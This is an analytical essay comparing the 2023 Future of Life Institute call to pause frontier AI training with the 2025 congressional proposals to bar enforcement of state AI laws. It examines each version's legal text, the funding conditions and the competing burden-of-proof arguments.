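# The 2023 AI Pause Letter and the 2025 Ban on State AI Laws: Which Moratorium Kept the Status Quo?

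## What the two proposals would have stopped

The two proposed moratoria, or temporary halts, would have applied to very different things. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm, published the pause letter, an open letter calling on AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The term "state-law moratorium" here covers all versions of that clause. The leading labs did not pause, and the Senate struck the state-law moratorium from the bill by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025.

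Supporters of both proposals said they wanted to hold things steady while people learned more. What counts as steady depends on the status quo, the state of affairs that an argument treats as its starting point. Whoever wants to depart from it carries the burden of proof, which is the duty to give reasons for the change. This burden matters most when the evidence is unclear, because the side that carries it then loses. It falls on those who want a pause if the starting point is an industry that trains a bigger model every year, but on the labs if the starting point is the set of models that existed in March 2023. The status quo in state law is also ambiguous, because states have long been free to legislate but most of their AI laws are new.

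### The pause letter

The central request of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was that all AI labs "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, was released eight days before the letter's date of 22 March and was the frontier at the time. The pause would therefore have covered only frontier training runs, meaning the training of models at or beyond the most capable level yet reached.

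According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and with the heads of several AI-focused nonprofits. The other signatories learned of it only when the Institute asked them to sign. By early May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The Institute acknowledged that some signers had hedged their support, and that people had maliciously added a few names before the official release.

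The Institute knew that "more powerful than GPT-4" gave no way to measure power. In its FAQ, it said that the total computation used in a training run is a good proxy for how powerful the resulting model will be, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but it did not propose a number. It also described the pause there as covering models "larger than GPT-4", which is a different test, because a smaller model can outperform a larger one if its developers train it better.

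The length of the pause was similarly loose. "At least 6 months" sets a minimum but no maximum, yet the Institute's FAQ gave the length simply as six months. The Institute conceded in the FAQ that the governance work it had in mind would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but hoped the pause would get that work started.

The Institute wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange that quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Unlike a voluntary agreement, which binds only the companies that join, a government moratorium is regulation and needs legal authority and inspection. The letter does not specify which governments should act or under what law.

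During the pause, labs and independent experts would together write shared safety protocols for advanced AI, and outside experts would audit and oversee them. Any system that followed the protocols had to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would have had to meet this standard, as prosecutors do in criminal trials. In a footnote, the Institute softened the phrase by citing as precedent an OECD principle against "unreasonable safety risk", which is much easier to satisfy.

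The Institute never explicitly wrote that training could restart only once the protocols existed, though that is the natural reading. The letter also sets a general rule that developers should build powerful systems only when they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, with more confidence required as the possible effects grow. But no one was responsible for deciding whether that standard had been met, so a lab that wanted to resume training in month seven and a critic who wanted it to wait could both have cited the letter in support.

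The pause would have let all AI development below the frontier continue. The Institute stated in the FAQ that systems already on the market could stay in use, and it expected the pause to affect only "a very small pool of actors". It wanted labs to continue their research but redirect it toward making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and robust. It also wanted lawmaking to speed up during the pause. Its list included new regulatory authorities for AI, the tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, an auditing and certification system, and liability for harm that AI causes.

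### Preemption and the budget process

The second proposal relied on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law under the clause of the Constitution that makes federal law supreme. Frazier and Thierer (2025), two supporters of the measure, classify it in their guide *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* as express preemption, in which Congress writes the prohibition on the states directly into a statute. Preemption often comes with a federal rule that replaces the state ones. This proposal included no such rule, although Congress could still have passed one later.

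The clause also depended on the distinction between AI-specific and generally applicable laws. An AI-specific law singles out AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. A generally applicable law treats AI like anything else. A ban on deceptive business practices, for example, applies whether a company deceives its customers with a chatbot or by post. One statute can contain both kinds of provision. Frazier and Thierer give the example of a state privacy law that applies to every company holding personal data. If the state amends it to require impact assessments only from companies using AI models, the amendment is AI-specific, while the rest of the law remains generally applicable.

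The proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws was part of a budget reconciliation bill, a type of fiscal bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority. Most other contested bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Republicans held 53 seats. Under the Byrd rule, senators can object to any provision in a reconciliation bill that has no effect on the budget, or whose budgetary effect is merely incidental to some other purpose. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on whether a provision complies. A ban on enforcing state AI laws is not obviously a budget measure, which led to most of the redrafting in June 2025.

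### The House version

The ban's first wording, in committee in May 2025, would have stopped states and localities from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. The version that the full House passed on 22 May, section 43201(c) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 1*, was a little narrower. It covered only laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" such models and systems that had "entered into interstate commerce".

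The ban prohibited states and cities from "enforcing" AI laws, so state legislatures could have kept passing them, but no state or city could have applied them until the ten years were up. Existing laws would also have been unenforceable during that time, because the section had no grandfather clause, the usual device for letting existing rules continue when Congress bars new ones.

The definitions covered much more than chatbots. An AI system was any tool, piece of hardware or data system that ran even partly on AI. An automated decision system was any computation that produced a simplified result, such as a score or a recommendation, and thereby replaced or materially shaped a human decision. It could use AI or machine learning, but statistical modeling or data analytics was enough, so a lender's credit score calculated with decades-old statistics would seem to fit.

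The exceptions came in two groups. The first concerned laws that help AI along or treat it neutrally, and it had three parts:

- The law's primary purpose and effect is to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline licensing, permitting, zoning, procurement and similar procedures so that people adopt AI more easily.
- The law imposes no substantive requirement on AI, such as a rule on design, performance, data handling, documentation, liability or tax, unless federal law imposes it or a generally applicable law imposes it in the same manner on other systems with comparable functions.
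- The law imposes no fee or bond unless the charge is reasonable, reflects costs and treats AI like comparable systems.

The second group had one exception, for any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty. Frazier and Thierer leave it out of their list. Under this exception, a state that had made some use of AI a crime could have kept prosecuting it, but a state that punished the same conduct only with civil fines could not have collected them.

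The word "and" joins the three parts of the first group, so on a literal reading a law had to satisfy all of them. An ordinary consumer-protection statute would then fail the first part, because speeding up the adoption of AI is not its primary purpose. Frazier and Thierer present the three as separate exceptions, any one of which would be enough, and that is surely closer to what supporters intended. Even on the literal reading, a court might have let a general statute stand by holding that it does not "regulate" AI, since the bill left the word undefined and courts often hesitate to read federal law as displacing the traditional powers of the states.

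The section created no agency to police the ban and no penalty for breaking it. Companies facing state lawsuits or fines would have enforced the ban by citing it in court. The section also gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its computer systems with commercial AI. Supporters cited that spending to argue that the moratorium belonged in a budget bill.

### The Senate's condition on broadband money

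Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, released a different version on 5 June. It attached the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42.45 billion federal fund that pays states to extend internet service. Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025) describes this version as replacing the flat ban with $500 million of new BEAD money for AI infrastructure, open only to states that paused their AI regulations.

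The legislative text was more complicated than that. The Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reproduces it in full. One subsection withheld money from any state that did not comply with the moratorium. The next, still under the heading "Moratorium", repeated the House prohibition almost word for word and applied it to every "eligible entity", the program's term for the states and territories that can receive its grants, without limiting it to those that took the new money. Under the revised exceptions, a generally applicable law no longer had to treat AI "in the same manner" as comparable systems, and common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case, was now named as an example of such a law. The text also dropped the exception for criminal penalties.

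Later in June the bill dropped the word "moratorium" too. Axios (2025) reported on 23 June that the text approved by the parliamentarian called the measure a "temporary pause". The Future of Life Institute had also called its own proposal a "pause" two years earlier. The ban would still last ten years, and the new name probably did little to satisfy the Byrd rule. Axios's sources credited two other changes: a new $25 million for service agreements on AI infrastructure, and a new official estimate that parts of the section would have a small budgetary effect. The revision also tied the ban more closely to the grant, so that it would bind states that accepted money after the bill became law.

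On paper this was a large retreat from the House version, because a state could now refuse the grant and keep enforcing its laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025), Cruz's committee stressed that the pause would bind a state "if-and only if" it chose to take a share of the $500 million. Meanwhile, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promoted the bill as "a single national standard for AI" that would end the chaos of 50 different state laws, which supporters called the patchwork. But a condition that any state may decline produces a single standard only if hardly any state can afford to decline it.

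### Was all $42.45 billion at stake?

Whether states could afford to refuse depended on which money counted as obligated, meaning legally committed to a recipient. By June 2025 the federal government had obligated the original $42.45 billion to the states, but the states had not yet committed it to the companies that would build the networks. Cruz's office argued that the condition could apply only to the new $500 million because the original money was already obligated to the states, and said the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed this.

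Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, read the text as applying the AI condition to the whole BEAD fund, not only the new money. Her *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* uses Utah as an example. Utah had $317 million in BEAD money and several AI laws, including one requiring businesses to disclose when customers are dealing with generative AI. On her reading, Utah would have to certify that it complied with the moratorium even if it wanted none of the new funds, and it could not pass the $317 million on to internet providers until it did. The federal agency running the program could also withdraw the money and offer it back with the AI condition attached. Under that interpretation, the new $500 million equaled 1.2 percent of the money that would become subject to the condition. Tech Policy Press' *Senate May Force States to Choose Between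 AI Oversight and Universal Broadband* gives much the same interpretation.

Bullock and Arnold (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, partly agreed with Cruz. In *The AI Moratorium*, they accepted that the subsection withholding funds reached only new money. But a separate provision let the Commerce Department take back "grant funds" from a state that broke the moratorium, with no limit on which funds or when the state had received them. A state that accepted one dollar of the $500 million and later violated the ban, even by accident, could lose its whole broadband allocation. A state that refused the new money was safer, but if Commerce withdrew its old grant for some other reason, such as poor performance, the replacement would come with the AI condition.

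The text kept changing during the debate. According to the Center for American Progress (2025), a think tank critical of the measure, Bloomberg reported on 26 June that the parliamentarian had advised Cruz to rewrite the provision after all, and a draft released the next day addressed nearly every problem the Center had found with the existing funds. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, were less satisfied and still considered the issue unresolved on the afternoon of 30 June.

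By then the disagreement had narrowed. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) gives the last positions of both offices. Cruz's side accepted that a state could lose its existing grant if it took the extra money and then broke the terms. Cantwell's remaining objection was that the Commerce Secretary, who had to approve every state's spending plan, could reject one that did not include the new money. So the claims that all $42.45 billion was automatically frozen and that only $500 million was ever at risk both look too strong for the final text.

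States might have risked lawsuits as well as the loss of a grant. Bullock and Arnold thought private companies could probably enforce the ban themselves, because the text stated a plain prohibition and did not leave enforcement to the Commerce Department. They pointed to the Airline Deregulation Act, under which the Supreme Court in 1992 let airlines sue to block state rules. An AI company that expected a state to sue it could have asked a federal judge to declare the state's law unenforceable, or waited for the suit and raised the moratorium as a defense.

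### The five-year text

The last version came from a bargain between Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the measure. Blackburn wanted to protect children's safety laws and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which guards performers against AI cloning of their voices. Their amendment of 29 June cut the pause from ten years to five. It also listed examples of generally applicable law: laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, rights of publicity, and a person's name, image, voice or likeness.

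The list ended with a qualification. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, a press release from Cantwell's side, quotes the clause at length. To keep its exemption, a law would have had to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI models and systems, while reasonably carrying out its broader purpose. A judge would therefore have had to decide both whether a child-safety statute belonged to one of the named categories and whether it burdened AI too heavily.

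Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a second commentary under that title, argued that the test would defeat the exemptions it was attached to. The ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so its burden on them is close to disproportionate by design. The sentence could be read as applying the test only to common law, the last item in the list, but they thought the placement of a comma made that reading less likely. They also thought it made little sense, since general doctrines such as negligence are the least likely to single out AI. The AFL-CIO, a labor federation, still warned that companies would use the test to escape long-standing common-law rules on fraud and negligence.

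The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* gives the main opposing reading. R Street, a free-market think tank and Thierer's employer, held that the amendment only clarified an existing exemption. It expected the abuse to come from the states instead, which would present AI rules as general laws to qualify for the exemption. That may well have happened with some statutes. But the ELVIS Act would still have had to pass the burden test as written, so Arnold and Bullock have the better argument on the law that Blackburn most wanted to save.

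The quoted clause did not specify who would have to prove whether a burden was undue, so courts would have had to decide. Axios (2025), reporting on the collapse of the deal, described the clause as requiring states to prove that their laws imposed no undue burden, and Cantwell's office read it the same way. If that reading was right, a state with an uncertain case would have lost its law.

Blackburn dropped the compromise within about a day and backed removing the provision, and the Senate never adopted the five-year text. On 1 July, senators struck down the funding condition, not the House's flat ban. Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025) summarizes that condition as a freeze for jurisdictions seeking a share of the $500 million. Later writing sometimes gives the impression that the senators rejected the House version. *State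 Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026), for instance, describes the vote as a rejection of section 43201(c) and quotes the early committee wording.

### The terms compared

The proposals differ most in how they would have ended. The pause letter combined a minimum period with a safety standard, even if that standard was hard to apply. Every version of the state-law moratorium would have lasted until a set date, when the states would have regained their powers whether or not Congress had studied AI or passed a federal AI law by then.

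| | Pause letter (March 2023) | House text (22 May 2025) | Senate funding condition (June 2025) | Blackburn-Cruz text (29 June 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Target** | AI labs | States and localities | States and localities seeking BEAD money | Same as the Senate condition |
| **Length** | At least 6 months, no maximum | 10 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| **Scope** | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Enforcement of laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems | Same laws as the House text | Same laws, subject to the new exemptions |
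| **Exceptions** | Products already on the market; all other AI research | Laws that ease AI adoption; generally applicable laws that treat AI like comparable systems; provisions with criminal penalties | Laws that ease AI adoption; generally applicable laws, including common law; no criminal-penalty exception in the 5 June text | Adds named categories such as child safety and voice or likeness, if they place no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI |
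| **Means of enforcement** | Voluntary, public and verifiable; government moratorium as fallback | Preemption, applied by courts | Denial or withdrawal of grants; probably private lawsuits too | Same as the Senate condition |
| **Condition for ending** | Audited protocols that make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" (implied) | Expiry of the 10 years | Expiry of the 10 years | Expiry of the 5 years |

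## The case for pausing training and letting states legislate

The Future of Life Institute called for the 2023 pause on training and lobbied against the 2025 ban on state AI laws. Both positions put the burden of proof on developers. The Institute holds that developers should show a powerful system is safe before they build it, and that legislators need not wait for proof of harm before regulating them.

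### The race as the departure

The Future of Life Institute described the AI race, rather than the pause, as the interruption of the normal course of things. Its letter said that "recent months" had seen the labs "locked in an out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their creators, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". It called the pause "merely a stepping back" from this race, one that would leave society with all the AI it already had.

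The next model would also have been a large step. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a brief for lawmakers that came out three weeks after the letter, includes an estimate that OpenAI used about eight times as much computing power for GPT-4 as the next most demanding model needed, and about 70 times as much as for GPT-3. When one generation differs that much from the last, a lab that carries on as before is changing the situation a great deal.

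The Future of Life Institute wrote that during the pause people could enjoy an "AI summer", a play on "AI winter", the researchers' term for periods when funding and interest in the field collapsed. People would "reap the rewards" of existing systems, and society would get "a chance to adapt". In its newsletter that month, the Institute gave its key message as "Our societies need time to adapt." This is a good argument about GPT-4 in particular. The model was so new that hardly anyone had worked out what it was useful for, and a six-month wait for its successor would probably have done users little harm. The argument weakens as the wait gets longer, and opponents of the pause saw the halt as the departure from the status quo.

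The Institute also objected to who was deciding. Its letter asked, among other questions, whether to automate away all the jobs and whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization", and said that "such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". The objection is partly about knowledge, since the Institute thought that no single company could forecast what such systems would do to society, and partly about authority, since even a well-informed chief executive has no mandate to choose for everyone. The remedy fits this objection awkwardly, because the Institute first asked those same executives to act and turned to governments only as a fallback.

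The Future of Life Institute had a practical reason for asking the labs first. In its FAQ, it guessed that the labs "themselves would like a pause" but felt pressure to keep up with one another. A lab that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, and a public commitment by all of them removes that disadvantage. The Institute's only evidence that the labs wanted a pause was their leaders' public statements about risk.

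### How the burden falls on developers

The argument for a pause needs evidence of danger, because otherwise speculation alone could hold up any invention. The Institute's April brief cited a 2022 survey of more than 700 AI experts. Nearly half of those who answered gave at least a 10 percent chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad", on the level of human extinction. The Institute's FAQ cited a drug-discovery model that researchers had shown could design biochemical weapons. The survey shows that worry was common among experts, but it doesn't show that they were right. The pause would not have applied to the drug model, which was a specialized system.

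The Institute then set out its rule that confidence must come before building and rise with the stakes. Because this confidence "must be well justified", ignorance counts against the developer. Under this rule, if nobody can predict what a larger model will do, training stops until somebody has good reason to be confident in it. With ordinary software, the same ignorance lets the release go ahead, because nobody can show harm.

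The Institute tried to show that OpenAI had already accepted the principle. In the letter, it quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and answered, "We agree. That point is now." But OpenAI's statement that review "may be important" one day fell short of agreeing to prove its safety to outsiders before every large training run.

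The Institute's demands became firmer over time. In its April brief, it made explicit a condition that the letter had only implied, that the labs should pause "until they have protocols in place" to make their systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. It also wanted governments to require a risk assessment for access to large amounts of computing power, and outside certification before high-risk systems went into use. In September, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) called for licenses that would depend on developers "proving their systems are safe, secure, and ethical".

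Two years later, the Institute's proposal had no time limit. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reproduces the Institute's October 2025 statement, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans, until there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* quotes a supporter who called this "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures, though it would have almost the same effect as a ban on a developer who could not meet the requirement.

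Critics doubt that anyone could meet this standard. Out of Control's essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* opposes approving AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines, and raises the practical problem of "what safety means, who defines it, and how long the proof takes". Shapira hosted a debate on the same problem in late 2025, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, between Tegmark, the Institute's co-founder, and Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Ball said that aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for specific facts about a plane's parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine, rather than proof that the plane will never crash. He questioned what the corresponding facts would be for a system that can do almost anything.

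Tegmark answered that the law should target harms instead of designs. Legislators would name outcomes that society will not accept, such as a model that teaches terrorists to make bioweapons, and the company would have to calculate the risk. Tegmark said that builders of nuclear reactors already have to calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years.

Tegmark's other main example was thalidomide, the morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects around 1960. He said that it had harmed more than a hundred thousand American babies, but the worldwide total was probably nearer 10,000. Few of those babies were American because an FDA reviewer had refused to approve the drug without better evidence, which supports his case better than his own account did.

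This settles who has to produce the evidence, but not how. Tegmark said that he and three MIT students had tried to calculate how often the most popular proposal for controlling superintelligence would fail, and got 92 percent in their most optimistic scenario. No company could pass a safety test with that failure rate, so the test would effectively ban the most powerful systems until somebody found a better method, which is what the Institute wants.

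### The campaign against the state-law moratorium

The Institute was asking for state AI laws before Congress tried to block them. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required the largest AI developers to do safety testing. Aguirre (2024), the Institute's executive director, responded in *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047* that it was time for legislation "at the state, federal, and global levels".

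Jason Van Beek, who had spent two decades as a Senate aide, ran the Institute's government affairs when the state-law moratorium appeared. He told Obsolete for its article *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* that the moratorium's progress caught him off guard. He had thought it was so clearly a policy proposal that it could not survive the Byrd rule.

The Future of Life Institute's *Senate Rejects Ban on AI Regulation* (2025), its newsletter after the vote, collects the Institute's main criticisms of the ban. The Institute wrote that the House measure amounted to "giving Big Tech a free pass for the next decade". Tegmark called it a "Big Tech power grab". Van Beek said that if it became law, a nail salon in Washington "would have more rules to follow than the AI companies". He also accused its supporters of wanting to go "full speed ahead" while "completely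 unprepared" for foreseeable problems. The Institute had similarly warned in 2023 against a rush "unprepared into a fall".

The nail-salon line is wrong if taken literally, because states could still have enforced generally applicable laws, such as those on civil rights and defective products, against AI companies. The moratorium's supporters pointed this out in R Street's *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, but the laws they listed mostly apply after a product has hurt someone. The line is fair as a comparison of permission in advance, since a nail salon needs a license before it opens and an AI company needs none to train or release a model. The comparison was just as fair before anyone proposed the moratorium, because states were not licensing frontier models then either.

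"Power grab" is harder to assess. OpenAI, Meta, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had all asked the White House to seek federal preemption of state AI laws. A tech lobbyist told Obsolete that the moratorium was a "fluke" that came from Andreessen Horowitz, and that the bigger companies wanted it but feared looking greedy. So the industry pressure was real, even if "Big Tech" was not the main author. The phrase also leaves out that elected members of Congress would have enacted the ban. The objection to "unelected tech leaders" therefore applies to the ban only if Congress was handing the decision to the companies by removing state rules and putting nothing in their place.

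Marc Rotenberg, a privacy lawyer who had signed the pause letter, made roughly that argument with two colleagues in *Proposed Moratorium on US State AI Laws is Short-Sighted and Ill-Conceived* (Rotenberg, Hickok and Randolph, 2025). They wrote that Congress would be "freezing action while the tech industry continues to advance at breakneck speed". State officials also objected on federalism grounds. Supporters of the pause worried mainly that labs were moving faster than governments. The pause was meant to narrow that gap, while a ten-year stop on state enforcement would have widened it.

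### The premise behind both positions

The two positions share the premise that an untested technology needs permission and public rules do not. Tegmark relied on it in the debate when he complained that the US had "more regulations on sandwiches than superintelligence". Restaurants have to pass inspections and drugmakers have to run trials, so letting AI labs skip such steps is, in his words, "corporate welfare". His baseline is how other industries are treated, which is broader than the letter's baseline of the AI that existed in March 2023. It also applies to both moratoria, since unlicensed training and a ban on state enforcement would each exempt AI companies from oversight that other companies have to accept.

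Supporters of the state-law moratorium also appealed to equal treatment, because they wanted AI to fall under the same general laws as everything else. Ball wanted the government to regulate AI much as it has regulated computers and software. The two sides disagree about which industries AI resembles.

The Institute treats technologies and rules differently because mistakes with them have different consequences. A legislature can repeal a bad law, but nobody can recall an AI system that has taken control. Tegmark accepted that society was right to learn from accidents with fire and cars, and to add fire codes and seatbelts later. But he argued that one mistake is too many with some technologies, including hydrogen bombs and superintelligence.

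Ball doubted that rules are so easy to undo. The FDA tests drugs on large populations, he said, because its founders assumed that a disease works much the same way in everyone. Medicine now needs more personal treatments, but the people who run the existing trials have an interest in keeping the system as it is. He concluded that every such system carries a "similarly high burden of proof." That is a fair objection to the idea that public rules need no justification, and it applies most strongly to the licensing the Institute wants. But he also agreed that lawsuits deal badly with the worst risks, because the damages could exceed everything a company owns, and that other public policy makes sense there. He would put the controls elsewhere, for example on orders for synthetic DNA, but he conceded much of what the Institute needs to justify acting before a catastrophe.

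The premise supports most state laws less strongly. Tegmark himself said that society could keep learning from mistakes with AI tools such as self-driving cars. Many of the laws that the moratorium threatened covered deepfakes, rent-setting software and similar products, where a single mistake is harmful but survivable.

The Institute bases its case for those laws on the harm AI products already do, especially to children, and on the value of a precedent. According to openparliament.ca, Tegmark told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he would start with child safety because it was "so incredibly politically salient and winnable". Once that precedent existed, legislators could add standards on bioweapons and on systems able to overthrow a government. Ball feared that regulation would expand in the other direction, with a regulator created to prevent catastrophes ending up blocking useful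 products because they threaten jobs.

### The charge of inconsistency

The Institute asked for a moratorium in 2023 and denounced one in 2025, and its earlier wording makes this look worse. In the April 2023 brief, it defended the pause by saying it would "hold the moving target still" while policymakers caught up. Adam Thierer of R Street gave a similar reason for his "learning period", a time-limited stop on new AI regulation while policymakers study the technology. The Institute had also recommended national AI agencies partly because they reduce "the risk of a patchwork approach". Two years later, the patchwork was a central complaint of its opponents. A hostile reader could conclude that the Institute likes moratoria and uniform rules whenever they slow AI down.

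A person can consistently support one moratorium and oppose another, depending on what each would stop and why. The Institute wanted training to stop so that governments would have time to make rules. Someone who wants that has good reason to oppose a measure that stops state governments from applying the rules they make.

The Institute wanted national agencies in place of a patchwork, but the 2025 bill created none. AI Frontiers called the measure "a prohibition, not preemption" because no federal standard would have filled the gap. *Head of US Policy on the White House AI legislative recommendations* (Jones, 2026) contains a later statement by the Institute's Michael Kleinman against "federal preemption without meaningful guardrails", which suggests that he might accept preemption with guardrails. The introduction to the statement seems less open to compromise, since it describes preemption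 as something that only Big Tech thinks is a good idea.

The Institute also supported state laws outside the 2025 debate over the ban. Its April 2023 brief recommended more laws requiring chatbots to identify themselves and cited a California law as an example. After the Senate vote, Kleinman (2025), in *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*, applauded California's governor for signing SB 53, another AI safety law.

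The Institute therefore does not contradict itself, but it seems to prefer whichever level of government is willing to regulate. That preference is reasonable if AI is as dangerous as the Institute believes. A reader who thinks the danger is small has little reason to put a heavier burden on developers than on regulators.

### New regulators and the claim to hold things steady

The Institute described the pause as holding a target still, which is accurate for frontier training but not for the law, because the Institute wanted lawmaking to speed up during the pause. The April brief proposed national agencies, based on a plan by the economist Anton Korinek, that would decide which advanced systems to oversee, order impact assessments, audit companies and act against the risks they found. Governments would monitor the use of computing power in data centers, and chips would carry software that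 could alert regulators to unauthorized training runs. Developers of general-purpose systems would be strictly liable for harm, meaning they would have to pay even if they had been careful. By the Institute's account, the US then had only a general, voluntary framework for assessing AI risk.

It is consistent to stop one thing in order to change another, but the Institute cannot then claim the advantage of the status quo for both. Tech Policy Press' *Why Both Sides Are Right and Wrong About a Moratorium* quotes Thierer's view that a learning period "should block the establishment of any new general-purpose AI regulator". Such a regulator was the first item on the letter's list of governance measures, so on this question the Institute was asking for a change to the existing arrangement that Thierer was defending.

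The timetable makes the claim harder to defend. In its March 2023 newsletter, the Future of Life Institute wrote that its governance measures should be in place "before AI labs train even larger models". Those measures included institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption that AI would cause, and such institutions take years to build. If the Institute meant this literally, the six months were the first stage of a permanent system in which frontier training needs official approval. Aguirre came close to saying so in September 2023, when he said he wanted leaders to be able to "steer and halt development" and complained that "the steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now".

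By 2026 the Institute was openly asking for a change. In *White House working group on AI*, Hardin (2026) published Aguirre's response to reports that the White House might begin testing powerful models before their release. Aguirre welcomed the news as a recognition that "the status quo is unacceptable" and compared such oversight to the rules for aviation, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power. That comparison is a firmer basis for the Institute's position than the claim to be stepping back, but it requires the Institute to show that AI is dangerous enough to belong with those industries. Otherwise developers don't have to prove safety in advance.

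## The case for continuing development and halting new state laws

Adam Thierer of R Street opposed the pause on AI training in April 2023, and thirteen months later he proposed a pause on AI regulation. Both positions follow from his view of the burden of proof, which is the reverse of the Future of Life Institute's. Thierer holds that people may build and use AI unless someone shows a real harm, and that legislators who want a new AI law must show that existing law cannot deal with that harm.

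### Existing law as the ordinary course

Thierer answered the pause letter in the R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, written with Brent Orrell of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, and Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution. The three wrote that civil rights, consumer protection and other laws "already govern algorithmic systems". They said agencies could recall defective products, courts could apply the common law, and legislators could add new tools "as actual, rather than anticipated, problems arise". In their view, AI companies in March 2023 were developing a technology under existing law, as companies ordinarily do.

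The three had served on a US Chamber of Commerce commission on AI, and they drew much of their evidence about the harm of waiting from its hearings. Researchers at the Cleveland Clinic had told them about AI that detects strokes, heart attacks and cancers early, and about new treatments for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's. The three also expected AI to make nuclear reactors more efficient and help control fusion reactors, which would lower the cost of energy. They wrote that a pause might delay or prevent these advances.

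These examples apply to a broader pause than the one the Institute requested. The three described the letter as a call to "freeze deployment and research", but it covered only frontier training runs, so hospitals could have kept using and improving specialized diagnostic tools. The loss from a pause is whatever a more capable general model would have added during the delay, which is probably modest for six months and could be very large for a pause with no end date.

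The second drawback was strategic. Thierer and his co-authors warned that a "unilateral halt" would erode democracies' lead over rivals such as China, and noted that the Soviet Union had kept developing biological weapons in breach of a treaty. The Institute had wanted all key actors to join, but it had no agreement with Chinese labs and no inspection system, and the Soviet case shows that signing an agreement does not guarantee compliance.

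On the Technology Liberation Front, a tech policy blog, Thierer also endorsed a Bloomberg editorial about the letter. The editors saw little harm in a brief pause that drew attention to safety, but they worried more about the letter's demand for confidence before building. They called it "a formula for outright stagnation", because nobody can be fully confident that a technology will do only good. That overstates the letter, which asked for confidence that the risks would be manageable, not that there would be none. The editors were right, though, that a permanent rule of this kind would matter much more than a six-month delay.

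Their alternative was trial and error. Reason (2023), a libertarian magazine, defended OpenAI's practice of releasing weaker systems first and learning from them, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as a way to avoid "one shot to get it right" situations. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* gives this approach some theoretical support. In its economic model, faster adoption is generally better if regulators learn about harms by watching AI in use, because they discover the harms sooner. The case is stronger when society can reverse the adoption, which the Institute argues it could not do with the most powerful systems.

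### Ng and LeCun on research and products

Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued against the pause in an online discussion on 7 April 2023, transcribed in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*. LeCun called the pause "a new wave of obscurantism". He wanted governments to regulate products that reach the public, as they do with drugs, cars and airplanes, and to leave research alone. He compared the pause to the Ottoman Empire's resistance to the printing press, which he said turned a scientific power into a backwater.

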